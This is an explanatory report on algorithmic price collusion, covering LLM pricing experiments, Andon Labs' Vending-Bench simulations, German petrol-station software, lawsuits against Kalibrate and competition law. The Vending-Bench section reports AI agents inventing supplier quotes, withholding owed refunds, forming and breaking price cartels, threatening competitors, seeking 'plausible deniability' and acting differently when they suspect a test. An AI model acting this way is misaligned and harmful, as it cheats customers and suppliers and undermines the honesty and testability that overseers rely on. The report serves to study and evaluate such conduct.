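A real authority would find this hard to copy because it doesn't know the competitive price. Sellers also usually pay damages years later in one sum, whereas Garra's agents lost a little in every round. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but part of that is ordinary competition, since another seller also lowers the competitive price. Each experimental condition had seven runs, so Garra describes the results as exploratory.

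The warning reduced prices much less than the anti-collusion instruction given to GPT-5-mini. The models and the wording both differed, so it is hard to say which caused the difference.

### Is it collusion?

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning programs produce without human design. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses an even broader definition, which covers any undesired cooperation between autonomous agents. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law. Nobody disputes the term when agents agree on prices by email, as some have in simulated vending businesses, but the sellers in these experiments exchanged no messages.

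Under a narrower definition, high prices count as collusion only if sellers sustain them through reward and punishment, with each seller keeping its price up because it expects a cut to provoke retaliation. Otherwise, the sellers may have failed to find the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little to customers, who pay too much either way. It does matter for predicting how better models will behave, because they should find the competitive price on their own but might also be better at rewarding and punishing each other.

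Some of the high prices seem to result from sellers failing to find the most profitable price. In one run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices assumed in round 2 that 1.60 was reasonable and settled there. The other seller ended at 1.55, close to its most profitable reply of about 1.53. Both prices were above the competitive level, and neither depended on a threat. GPT-5-mini's price of 2.31 is also hard to explain as successful collusion, because the sellers would have earned far more by lowering their prices together.

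Keppo and colleagues' tests of short-sighted sellers, which were told to count only the current round's profit, are better evidence that poor searching doesn't fully explain the results. The short-sighted DeepSeek sellers found the competitive price almost exactly, but DeepSeek charged 22% more when future profits counted too. A seller that couldn't find the competitive price should have missed it in both cases. Poor searching can't be ruled out in the same way for GPT-5-mini, because its short-sighted sellers missed the competitive price by 29%.

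Fish and colleagues checked the price records for signs that agents punished competitors' price cuts. With the profit prompt, a competitor's cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.010 by the agent in the next round, and about half of any change in the agent's own price carried over from each round to the next. They consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but such mild punishment wouldn't deter a rational seller. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.66 for a single round, it gains about 7.4. The other seller's price then falls by about 0.027 and recovers over the following rounds, which costs the first seller only about 2.6 in total.

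The same calculation with Garra's estimates gives a cost of about 12, enough to make the price cut unprofitable, because prices in those runs took much longer to recover. But prices that hardly move may reflect habit more than retaliation. Garra's agents also reacted more strongly in the next round to a competitor's price when they had the undercutting prompt, which produced the lower prices, whereas Fish and colleagues found a stronger reaction with the prompt that produced higher prices.

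Records of ordinary price movements can't show how a seller would react to a sudden large cut, so the most informative experiments test the seller against a competitor that undercuts it. Bichler and colleagues tested a language model with the full record against a learning program called coin betting, which stayed one or two price steps below it. The language model kept its price high for about 200 rounds before giving up, a response too slow to be much of a deterrent, and coin betting earned 71% of the profits over the whole run.

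Bichler and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which replaces one seller's strategy with the best alternative anyone can find, lets the others respond as they normally would, and compares the seller's long-run profit with what it earned before. If no alternative earns noticeably more, the high prices are an equilibrium, in which each seller has good reason to keep its price up. If one does, the sellers were missing profit they could have earned. None of these studies ran that test on language models. The resetting method of Fish and colleagues would allow a simple version, in which researchers return to a late round of a finished run, force one seller to cut its price, and let both sellers continue to the end.

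## Simulated vending businesses: cartels, broken agreements and withheld refunds

The sellers in those pricing experiments could signal to each other only through their prices. Andon Labs, which ran the office shop with Anthropic, lets competing agents email each other in simulations with imaginary customers and money. Several recent models have used email to propose price-fixing to their competitors, and some then broke the agreements.

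### A year with a vending machine

In the Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, starts the agent with $500 and lasts a simulated year. The agent can search the internet, exchange emails, send money, restock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, and its instructions tell it to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the published score averages five runs, and this version added difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

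Arena is the competitive version. Each agent has its own machine at a shared location, and the agents can email, trade with and pay one another. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Arena's customers almost always buy the cheapest option, whereas in the market Fish and colleagues used, a seller that charged slightly more than its competitor still kept many of its customers.

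### The early failures

Andon Labs built the original version to test whether an agent could stay organised for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that the best models often could, but not reliably. The score was net worth, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

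Most failures began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. It could have waited a few hours, but it often concluded that something had gone badly wrong and based its later decisions on that belief. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the $2 daily fee, which had cost it $24 by then, to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 at one second's notice, although the supplier had delivered the goods.

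Running out of memory, which Backlund and Petersson suspected might be the problem, explains little about why the agents stopped making sales. The correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped was only 0.167.

These models are now old. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview with both founders of Andon Labs, Backlund said agents now survive the full year every time. Andon has shifted its attention from whether they make money to how.

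### Lies, refunds and cartels

The change began with Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism reported that its single-player average was just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that money came from lying to suppliers. According to the website Claude World, the agent told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got a 40% discount. It was also buying from others. In emails cited by Inc., it claimed that it had been quoted $0.50 to $0.80 for a packet of crisps, but Andon found no such quotes in the simulation.

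Opus 4.6 also promised refunds for faulty goods but kept the money. *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk (Petersson, 2026), showed its reasoning about a customer called Bonnie, whom it owed $3.50. The agent considered telling her that the payment was on its way, rejected this as dishonest, and decided to ignore her. It then decided to pay because answering more emails would cost more than $3.50, but later reconsidered not paying. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. In Arena, it recruited all three of its competitors, run by Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into a price cartel.

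OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved much better under the same instructions. It and Claude Opus 4.7 each received hundreds of refund requests, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 told suppliers about real quotes it had received elsewhere, whereas Opus 4.7 made them up. GPT-5.5 still earned more than Opus 4.7 in Arena. However, Andon also found GPT-5.5 taking part in price cartels. In five later Arena runs, it turned down every invitation to join one.

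Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported less price fixing by Claude Opus 4.8 than by its predecessors, and no other deception. But Opus 4.8 still sometimes divided products or customers with its competitors, and in one cartel it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, the reason was usually the risk of getting caught. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds, which would be safer for an operator whose monitoring is weak.

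Opus 4.8 also made much less money than Opus 4.7, mostly for reasons other than its good conduct. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted much higher prices from suppliers and often left its machine nearly empty. The model did better with a lower reasoning setting, so Andon suspected that its long reasoning made it compress its memory too often. Petersson later offered a second, compatible explanation, that Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training meant to teach business skills.

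Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a return to the earlier behaviour. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock. In the five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In Andon's other, unpublished business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

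Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may be part of the reason. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high, so it must have sent at least roughly 12 times as many coordinating emails.

Fable 5's reasoning is more troubling than its totals. In one run it ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm, but a handful of examples is too few to establish that.

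Fable 5 lied and colluded but finished last in Arena, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Misconduct was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success in these tests, though it may have increased earnings for the models that engaged in it.

### A floor of $2.15

In July 2026, Andon ran Arena with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one agreement. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

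A cent is enough when customers buy the cheapest drink. Suppose they want 300 bottles a day and every machine has plenty of stock:

| | Seller that cuts first | Each other seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| One charges $2.14, two charge $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 |

At the agreed price, each seller gets a third of the sales and makes 100 × $0.65 = $65. A seller that cuts its price gets all the sales and makes 300 × $0.64 = $192, nearly three times as much.

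The cut is so profitable because of the agreement. Competitors that trust it keep their prices high, so Sol could win every sale without offering customers a low price. Without the agreement, the three sellers might have undercut one another down to, say, $1.60, and the cheapest would then make 300 × $0.10, or $30.

The advantage lasts only until the others respond. If they cut prices almost to cost for the rest of the year, Sol gives up $65 a day. Keeping the agreement for three days earns $195, slightly more than the $192 from breaking it at once. Breaking it early therefore makes sense only if competitors are slow to notice, or will forgive and agree to another floor. It makes much more sense near the end of the year, when there is little future profit to lose.

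The effect of the lower price also depends on stock. If Sol had only 100 bottles in its machine and would have sold them all at the higher price, the lower price would have cost it a dollar, though the bottles would have sold sooner.

Customers pay more while a cartel holds. When a member breaks the agreement, the other members lose sales and customers save a little, in this case a cent a bottle. A count of broken agreements therefore measures dishonesty towards competitors, and a model could improve its score by keeping more of its price-fixing agreements.

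### The July results

Many news reports gave Opus 5's balance in this contest as $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both did so. In fact $11,181.87 was its average over five single-player runs, which was the highest on record but involved no competitors. In Arena it came second. The table combines TechFeed's balances with TechRepublic's figures on conduct:

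| Model | Final balance in Arena | Refunds paid over six Arena runs | Agreements broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | $655 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | $8.54 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | Not reported | 1 |

Sol made the most money even though it paid refunds of about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 paid about $1.42 a run, having reasoned that ignoring complaint emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. If it owed as much as Sol did, withholding refunds saved it a little over $100 a run, about a quarter of the amount by which it trailed Sol. A real shop that ignored nearly all complaints would probably lose more than that through disputed card payments and lost customers.

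It also recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a plan to divide products among the sellers. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that the model tried to become its competitors' wholesaler and put threats in business emails.

Agents could complain to the simulation's management, but every message got the same automatic reply saying the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever acted on one. TechRepublic compares this to companies where raising a problem changes nothing. The comparison is fair, but a real seller would also have to worry about regulators, courts and its bank.

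### "Whatever it takes"

One objection is that the agents did what they were told, because an operator who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has asked for ruthlessness, or at least hasn't ruled it out. Petersson answers that Andon never asks for collusion or fraud and only creates an environment where they are profitable, as they are in real life. For example, a person who cheats on taxes and gets away with it ends up with more money.

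GPT-5.5's conduct supports Petersson, because it had the same instruction as Opus 4.7 and still paid every refund, so the wording didn't require withholding them. But the wording could still have made misconduct more likely in models already prone to it. Fish and colleagues found that a single sentence in the prompt could change prices substantially, and Andon has not published a comparison in which the same models run the same business with a milder instruction. TechRepublic mentions a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model. An easy next test would be whether a sentence such as "pay valid refunds and don't discuss prices with competitors" does the same for a vending agent, as it might.

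Nobody had told Andon's agents that lying was part of the game, which weakens another objection, that lying in a game isn't really dishonest. People who play the board game Diplomacy betray their allies and remain honest in the rest of their lives, but they have all agreed to a game in which betrayal is allowed. Many people would also presumably pay the $3.50 even in a simulation.

### Did the agents know?

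Some of the agents evidently recognized that they were in a simulation. When Fable 5 considered withholding a refund, one of its reasons was that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson accepts that this is a serious problem, because an agent that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would with real customers.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make it behave better. Opus 4.8 once decided against a cartel because collusion was "probably against the rules", and it wondered what punishment the simulation might include. In another run it reasoned that the simulation allowed messages about prices, and went ahead. Because the same belief can encourage or discourage misconduct, it is hard to tell whether the published rates overstate or understate how often models would misbehave in real businesses.

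Andon proposes to fix this by copying a real business into a simulation. It takes an agent that has been running a real shop or radio station, keeps its full history up to a chosen moment, and simulates only what happens next. Petersson reports that agents then show far fewer signs of suspecting a test, especially in the first few turns. During the talk, he asked an agent in a copy of Andon's San Francisco shop whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a real store.

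The method also lets Andon repeat a test. A radio station run by Google's Gemini had once agreed to play a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. Andon replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The same technique would work well for refunds. Andon could send a copy of a shop the same complaint about a faulty product 25 times and count the refunds. Even 25 refunds out of 25 would be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 11%, but that result would still be much better evidence about a real shop than a year with simulated customers.

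### Few runs, and who ran them

Andon's samples are small because a run is long and expensive. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as large as 9 of 12 against 4 of 12 would turn up by chance about 10% of the time. Andon cautions that its finding about who starts cartels in Arena rests on only five runs. The agents in a run also react to one another, so a model's record depends on its opponents. For example, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, which it could do only because Fable 5 sent them.

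The evidence is stronger for the broad pattern than for the ranking of particular models. Invented quotes, withheld refunds and price agreements appeared in several generations of Claude, in both versions of the test. Much of the evidence for motives consists of short extracts that Andon chose from millions of words of reasoning. These show that certain reasoning occurred, but not how often.

Andon has commercial interests that could bias its reports in either direction. Anthropic was one of its first customers, which might have made it lenient towards Claude, but its harshest reports are about Claude. Andon also sells tests of AI misbehaviour, so it benefits from publicity about findings such as the vending machine cartel.

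### Anthropic's own reports

TechFeed notes that the Arena results appear to contradict Anthropic's announcement, made days earlier, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models.

Both findings can be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose Anthropic tests two models in 1,000 situations, most of them ordinary conversations and 20 of them competitive business. The older model deceives someone in 30 situations, none of them in business, and the newer one in 20, all of them in business. The newer model deceives less often overall, but a company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers should prefer the older one. Similarly, Andon's tests found no deception by Opus 4.8 apart from price fixing but a lot by Opus 5, the opposite of the order Anthropic's overall measure implies.

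Anthropic has disclosed results of this kind. It gave Andon its own section in the system card (a developer's public report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which described increasingly aggressive business behaviour.

### Real shops so far

Most of the trouble Petersson described at Andon's real businesses was much closer to Project Vend than to the misconduct in the simulations. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm, spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, was much harder to fool and refused to give even a free item to someone who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers.

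The San Francisco shop, run by a series of Claude models, took in $17,194 from 512 sales between early March and late June. Its language models cost $15,744 over the same period, or about $31 per sale, while the average sale was $34.

These shops are weak evidence that agents behave honestly in the real world. None of them had an AI competitor to email about prices, so they had no easy chance to form a cartel. Andon staff were also watching them, and customers could walk in and complain. Cartels formed in Arena because several agents sold the same product and could contact each other directly. Those conditions will become more common as more shops hand their pricing to agents. In Arena, the invitation to collude often came from another agent, so an operator needs to know how its own agent responds to such an invitation, even if that agent would never propose a cartel itself.

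## Petrol prices and the law on pricing software

Andon's real shops had no AI competitors, but petrol stations have competed through pricing software for years. Most of this software uses machine learning rather than language models, and it only sets prices. Economists have measured how prices changed when competing stations adopted it.

### Germany's petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel through apps. The same reports supply a station's software with its competitors' prices.

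The reports don't show which stations use software, so the researchers inferred it from how prices moved. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists the four signs they used: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week that best divided a station's record into a before and an after. They counted a station as an adopter if the best weeks for at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

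Some stations could meet the test by chance, because every record has a week that best fits a change, even if nothing changed. If the best weeks for the four signs fell at random across 100 weeks, about 36% of stations would have two within a four-week window, though a test that ignored weak changes would pick out fewer. The timing is better evidence, because most of the changes came in summer 2017, just as the software went on sale, whereas random changes would have been spread over the whole period.

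Stations that buy software may have better managers or be on busier roads. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that adopted, since head offices often help pay for new technology. A brand's decision shouldn't depend on who manages one station. But the method fails if head office changed something else at the same time, such as telling all its stations to aim for higher margins.

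A station's margin is the difference between its pump price and the wholesale price. The results depended on who else had adopted:

| Stations | Change in margin |
| --- | --- |
| All adopters, on average | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No significant increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopting | Up 30% to almost 40% |

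The higher figure in the last row comes from Clark and Ershov, and the lower one from a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should have helped stations without competitors too.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing software. By then, stations were more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow an increase.

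When competitors match price cuts quickly, a station can lose its reason to make them. Suppose two stations each sell 400 litres an hour at a margin of 9 cents a litre. One cuts its price by a cent a litre for a day and takes 200 litres an hour from the other until the other matches the cut. The first station earns an extra €12 an hour before the match and loses €4 an hour after it, compared with not cutting. Over 24 hours, the cut is profitable only if the competitor takes more than six hours to respond, and pricing software can respond in minutes.

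The year's delay is consistent with the programs having learned this from experience, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers did in simulation. But the data in the 2021 version ended in December 2018, so for stations that adopted in mid-2017, the evidence of higher margins comes from only about six months of prices. An unrelated change in 2018 that affected those markets more than others could produce the same pattern.

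The estimates also changed between versions. In 2021 the researchers used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise in margins of 9%. It is not known whether competing stations bought the same product, although Harrington (2024) says that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

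Laboratory evidence on adoption is weaker. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. It found only limited evidence that this favoured collusion.

### The suits over Kalibrate

American drivers have filed two proposed class actions accusing Kalibrate, a British-based company that sells fuel-pricing software, of helping stations fix prices.

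| | California | Pennsylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed | 22 June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Court | Federal court, Sacramento | Federal court, Eastern District of Pennsylvania |
| Fuel sellers sued | Marathon, 7-Eleven, Speedway, EG America, BP, TravelCenters, Walmart, Sam's Club, Circle K, Albertsons | Wawa, Speedway, KwikTrip, EG Retail, Murphy Oil, Quick Chek |
| Main law | Cartwright Act (state) | Sherman Act (federal) |
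| Reported rulings by early December 2026 | None | None |

Economides' California complaint, *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, is on behalf of three drivers and everyone else who has bought petrol since June 2022 at the defendants' stations using the tool. The defendants operate more than 1,700 stations in the state, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026).

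Economides alleges that stations give Kalibrate their past costs, sales volumes and margins, as well as their forecasts and plans. Kalibrate allegedly combines these with competitors' data to estimate how many drivers would go elsewhere after a price increase. Competitors' sales volumes would be especially useful for this estimate because, unlike petrol prices, they are secret.

The tool then sends prices to pumps and signs. A Kalibrate diagram in the complaint shows 80% of price changes going through automatically and 20% of sites flagged for review. The complaint also describes a menu for market-wide price changes, with options to "initiate change" or "follow restoration". A restoration is a large price increase by nearly all stations in an area at about the same time.

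Kalibrate denies coordinating prices, and its chief executive, Charles Wetzel, said the allegations misunderstand the industry (Novak, 2026, *AI Gas Price Platform Sued for Alleged Price Fixing*). The company argued that no fuel retailer would let its confidential information reach competitors, directly or through a tool. It has also said that each customer's prices depend only on data that customer enters. Economides contrasts this with advertising that promises "complete visibility on your competitors" and alleges that Kalibrate showed competitors' sales volumes in product demonstrations. The advertising is compatible with Kalibrate's account if "visibility" means public prices, but not if customers can see one another's volumes, so evidence about the demonstrations could matter a great deal.

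Walmart said it was reviewing the California complaint, and BP declined to comment, according to Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*. The companies in the Pennsylvania suit didn't immediately answer Novak's questions.

### How much did California's drivers overpay?

Economides estimates the average overcharge at about 6 cents a gallon, rising to 30 cents where many stations use Kalibrate. These figures are extrapolated from the German study rather than measured in California. Thirty cents is 4.5% of a pump price of about $6.67, and that price is high largely because of the war with Iran. There is no obvious reason why software that adds a few cents to a station's margin would add more when crude oil becomes more expensive. The 2021 version of the German study found an increase of 4 euro cents a litre where both stations in a two-station market adopted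 pricing software. That is about 17 US cents a gallon at the exchange rates of the time, a little over half of Economides's upper figure.

The German results also create a problem for the plaintiffs. Margins in Germany's smallest markets rose only when every station adopted pricing software, but the defendants control 26% to 41% of the stations in the local areas that the complaint lists. The plaintiffs could answer that a town with 52 stations contains many smaller markets, such as two stations at one junction. They could also argue that other stations may use Kalibrate, which keeps most of its customers' names confidential.

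The evidence from California itself is thin. Economides says that prices at one Albertsons station rose by 3 to 4 cents after it adopted the tool, but doesn't give the change at similar stations nearby. Margins at Marathon's Arco stations rose from about 37 cents a gallon to as much as 67 cents between 2021 and 2022. The complaint attributes this partly to a new strategy of favouring price over volume, which included using Kalibrate. The German evidence has the same problem, because a head office might have bought software and changed its strategy at the same time.

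### What counts as an agreement?

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. If two stations watch each other's signs and keep their prices up because each expects the other to match any cut, they haven't made an agreement, and US courts generally treat this as lawful. A plaintiff in federal court must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar prices alone aren't enough.

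When competitors hire the same vendor, plaintiffs usually allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department has been developing this theory for shared pricing platforms. It is hard to show that the customers agreed with one another rather than each buying a useful product independently. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, holding that competitors' separate decisions to buy such software didn't by themselves restrain trade. The plaintiffs in that case didn't claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

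Pooled data were central to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which the software used to advise all of them. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could keep selling to competing landlords but could no longer use their current private data to set one another's rents. Any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. RealPage also agreed to change features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a monitor, without admitting wrongdoing.

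The settlement therefore targets the sharing of current data, not the use of a shared vendor. A model can still learn from year-old leases how tenants respond to rents, but not whether a competitor cut its rent last week. ABC News reported that several state attorneys general are still suing RealPage and property managers.

Similar limits on Kalibrate would stop any sharing of sales volumes but wouldn't restrict the use of public prices, which were all the German stations needed to match each other's cuts. If each station had used a different program, there might have been no shared vendor or pooled data. The language models in the pricing experiments also reached prices above the competitive level, even though they had separate instructions and exchanged no messages. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company's own decision to adopt pricing software wouldn't break competition law in most countries.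 An email proposing a $2.15 price floor, like the one in Vending-Bench Arena, would look much more like an ordinary cartel.

### California and New York

California amended its Cartwright Act with Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to the industry from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, sets out the main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data, secret or not, to influence a price. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and separately bans coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

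The ban on conspiracies still requires an agreement, so it does more to clarify the older law than to extend it. The ban on coercion could apply without an agreement between competitors, for example if a fuel brand forced its franchisees to use the recommended price. Economides alleges that several brands control whether their franchisees adopt Kalibrate, but the complaint's first count relies on the conspiracy provision.

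The bill also made it easier to start a case. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it needn't include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This may not help the Kalibrate plaintiffs much, because federal courts generally apply their own rules on what a complaint must contain, even to state-law claims. About three and a half of the four years the suit covers also came before the new law took effect. Economides points out that the bill's drafters described it as a statement of existing law, which would help the plaintiffs with those earlier purchases if the court accepts that description.

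The Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* calls the case a possible early test of the law, which covers all kinds of products. Novak thinks the California suit may have a better chance than the one in Pennsylvania, where the plaintiffs rely on a federal statute that doesn't mention algorithms.

New York's law, which has applied since December 2025, is narrower and covers only residential rents. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects information from two or more owners, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. It applies even if the information is public, so a landlord could break it without the exchange of private data that the RealPage settlement restricts. But the law is much harder to apply to a landlord whose own agent only reads competitors' advertisements, because it is about software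 that coordinates between owners.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

European Union and UK law covers agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about Eturas, a Lithuanian online booking system whose administrator had sent travel agencies a message saying it would cap discounts at 3%. The court held that an agency that knew of the message might be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself from the plan. A petrol station that learned its pricing tool was coordinating increases and kept using it could face a similar argument.

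The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also treat a pricing algorithm as under its user's control, so a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming the program. The company is liable only if the practice is unlawful, though, and two agents that independently learn to match price cuts may never have the contact that a concerted practice requires.

Official advisers saw this gap years ago. As Clark and Ershov recount, a UK expert panel said in 2019 that the law might need to change if evidence emerged of algorithms coordinating by themselves. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission had suggested that, in that case, companies that broke competition law might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed. It also raised the possibility of making outside software suppliers liable.

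Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order for Kalibrate's records as part of an investigation into the company, but stressed that it had not concluded there was any wrongdoing. Economides described the inquiry as still open in June 2026. In November 2025 the bureau closed a separate inquiry into rent software because landlords' use of the software was too limited to support a civil case, according to Baker Botts' *Canada's Competition Bureau Offers Practical Guidance on Algorithmic Pricing*.

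### Data, prices or certificates

Regulators could limit which data pricing software may use, as the RealPage settlement does. A vendor can follow such a rule in advance, and an inspector can check which data the program receives. But a limit on private data wouldn't affect software that reads public prices. Hiding public prices would make it harder for drivers to find cheap fuel, and it wasn't a reliable remedy in Bichler and colleagues' simulations. Limits on data can also remove benefits. In the 2021 version of the German study, the highest prices at stations without local competitors fell after those stations adopted the software.

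A regulator could instead act against high prices whatever their cause, which would cover separate agents that never shared anything. But a real authority, unlike Garra's simulated regulator, doesn't know the competitive price. Economides says that California prices have been 40 to 50 cents a gallon higher since about 2015 than costs, regulation and taxes can explain. Albertsons is the only defendant alleged in the complaint to have used Kalibrate before 2020, so the tool can't easily explain the start of that gap. A rule against high margins could punish a station for a good location, and would give sellers a reason to inflate their costs to justify high prices.

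Clark and Ershov discuss a third possibility, in which authorities ban particular pricing rules or test programs in simulated markets before companies use them. People may hide their reasons for a price, but a program's pricing rule is in its code, and a regulator can run it against a competitor that cuts prices. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging programs that punish such cuts to keep prices high. However, an honest competitor also matches price cuts, and drivers benefit from the lower price that day. A test would have to run long enough to show whether the cuts eventually stop.

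It would also have to test programs together. The German stations' margins rose only when all the stations in a small market adopted pricing software, so testing one program against a human seller could have missed the problem. With 20 approved products there are 210 pairings, including each product with itself, and every major update would require new tests.

Certification would be harder still for language models, because their pricing rule isn't written in code that an inspector can read. One sentence in the prompt can change their prices substantially, so a certificate would have to cover the operator's instructions and the data the agent receives as well as the model. Some agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Even so, a test could catch the worst cases, such as an agent that accepts every invitation to fix prices.

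A cheaper first step would be the census of pricing software at petrol stations that Clark and Ershov propose. It could show whether stations in the same market use one vendor or several. Without it, a regulator can't tell whether a rule aimed at shared vendors would affect the stations whose margins rose.

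## Limits, reversals and liability: what would contain these failures

Regulators have few rules for pricing software, but since July 2011 US stockbrokers have had to limit what their trading programs can do. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had some limits on paper, but on 1 August 2012 one of its programs lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. Knight's first estimate, which people still quote, was $440 million.

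### Knight Capital

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

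In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme opened on 1 August, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop, and it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others.

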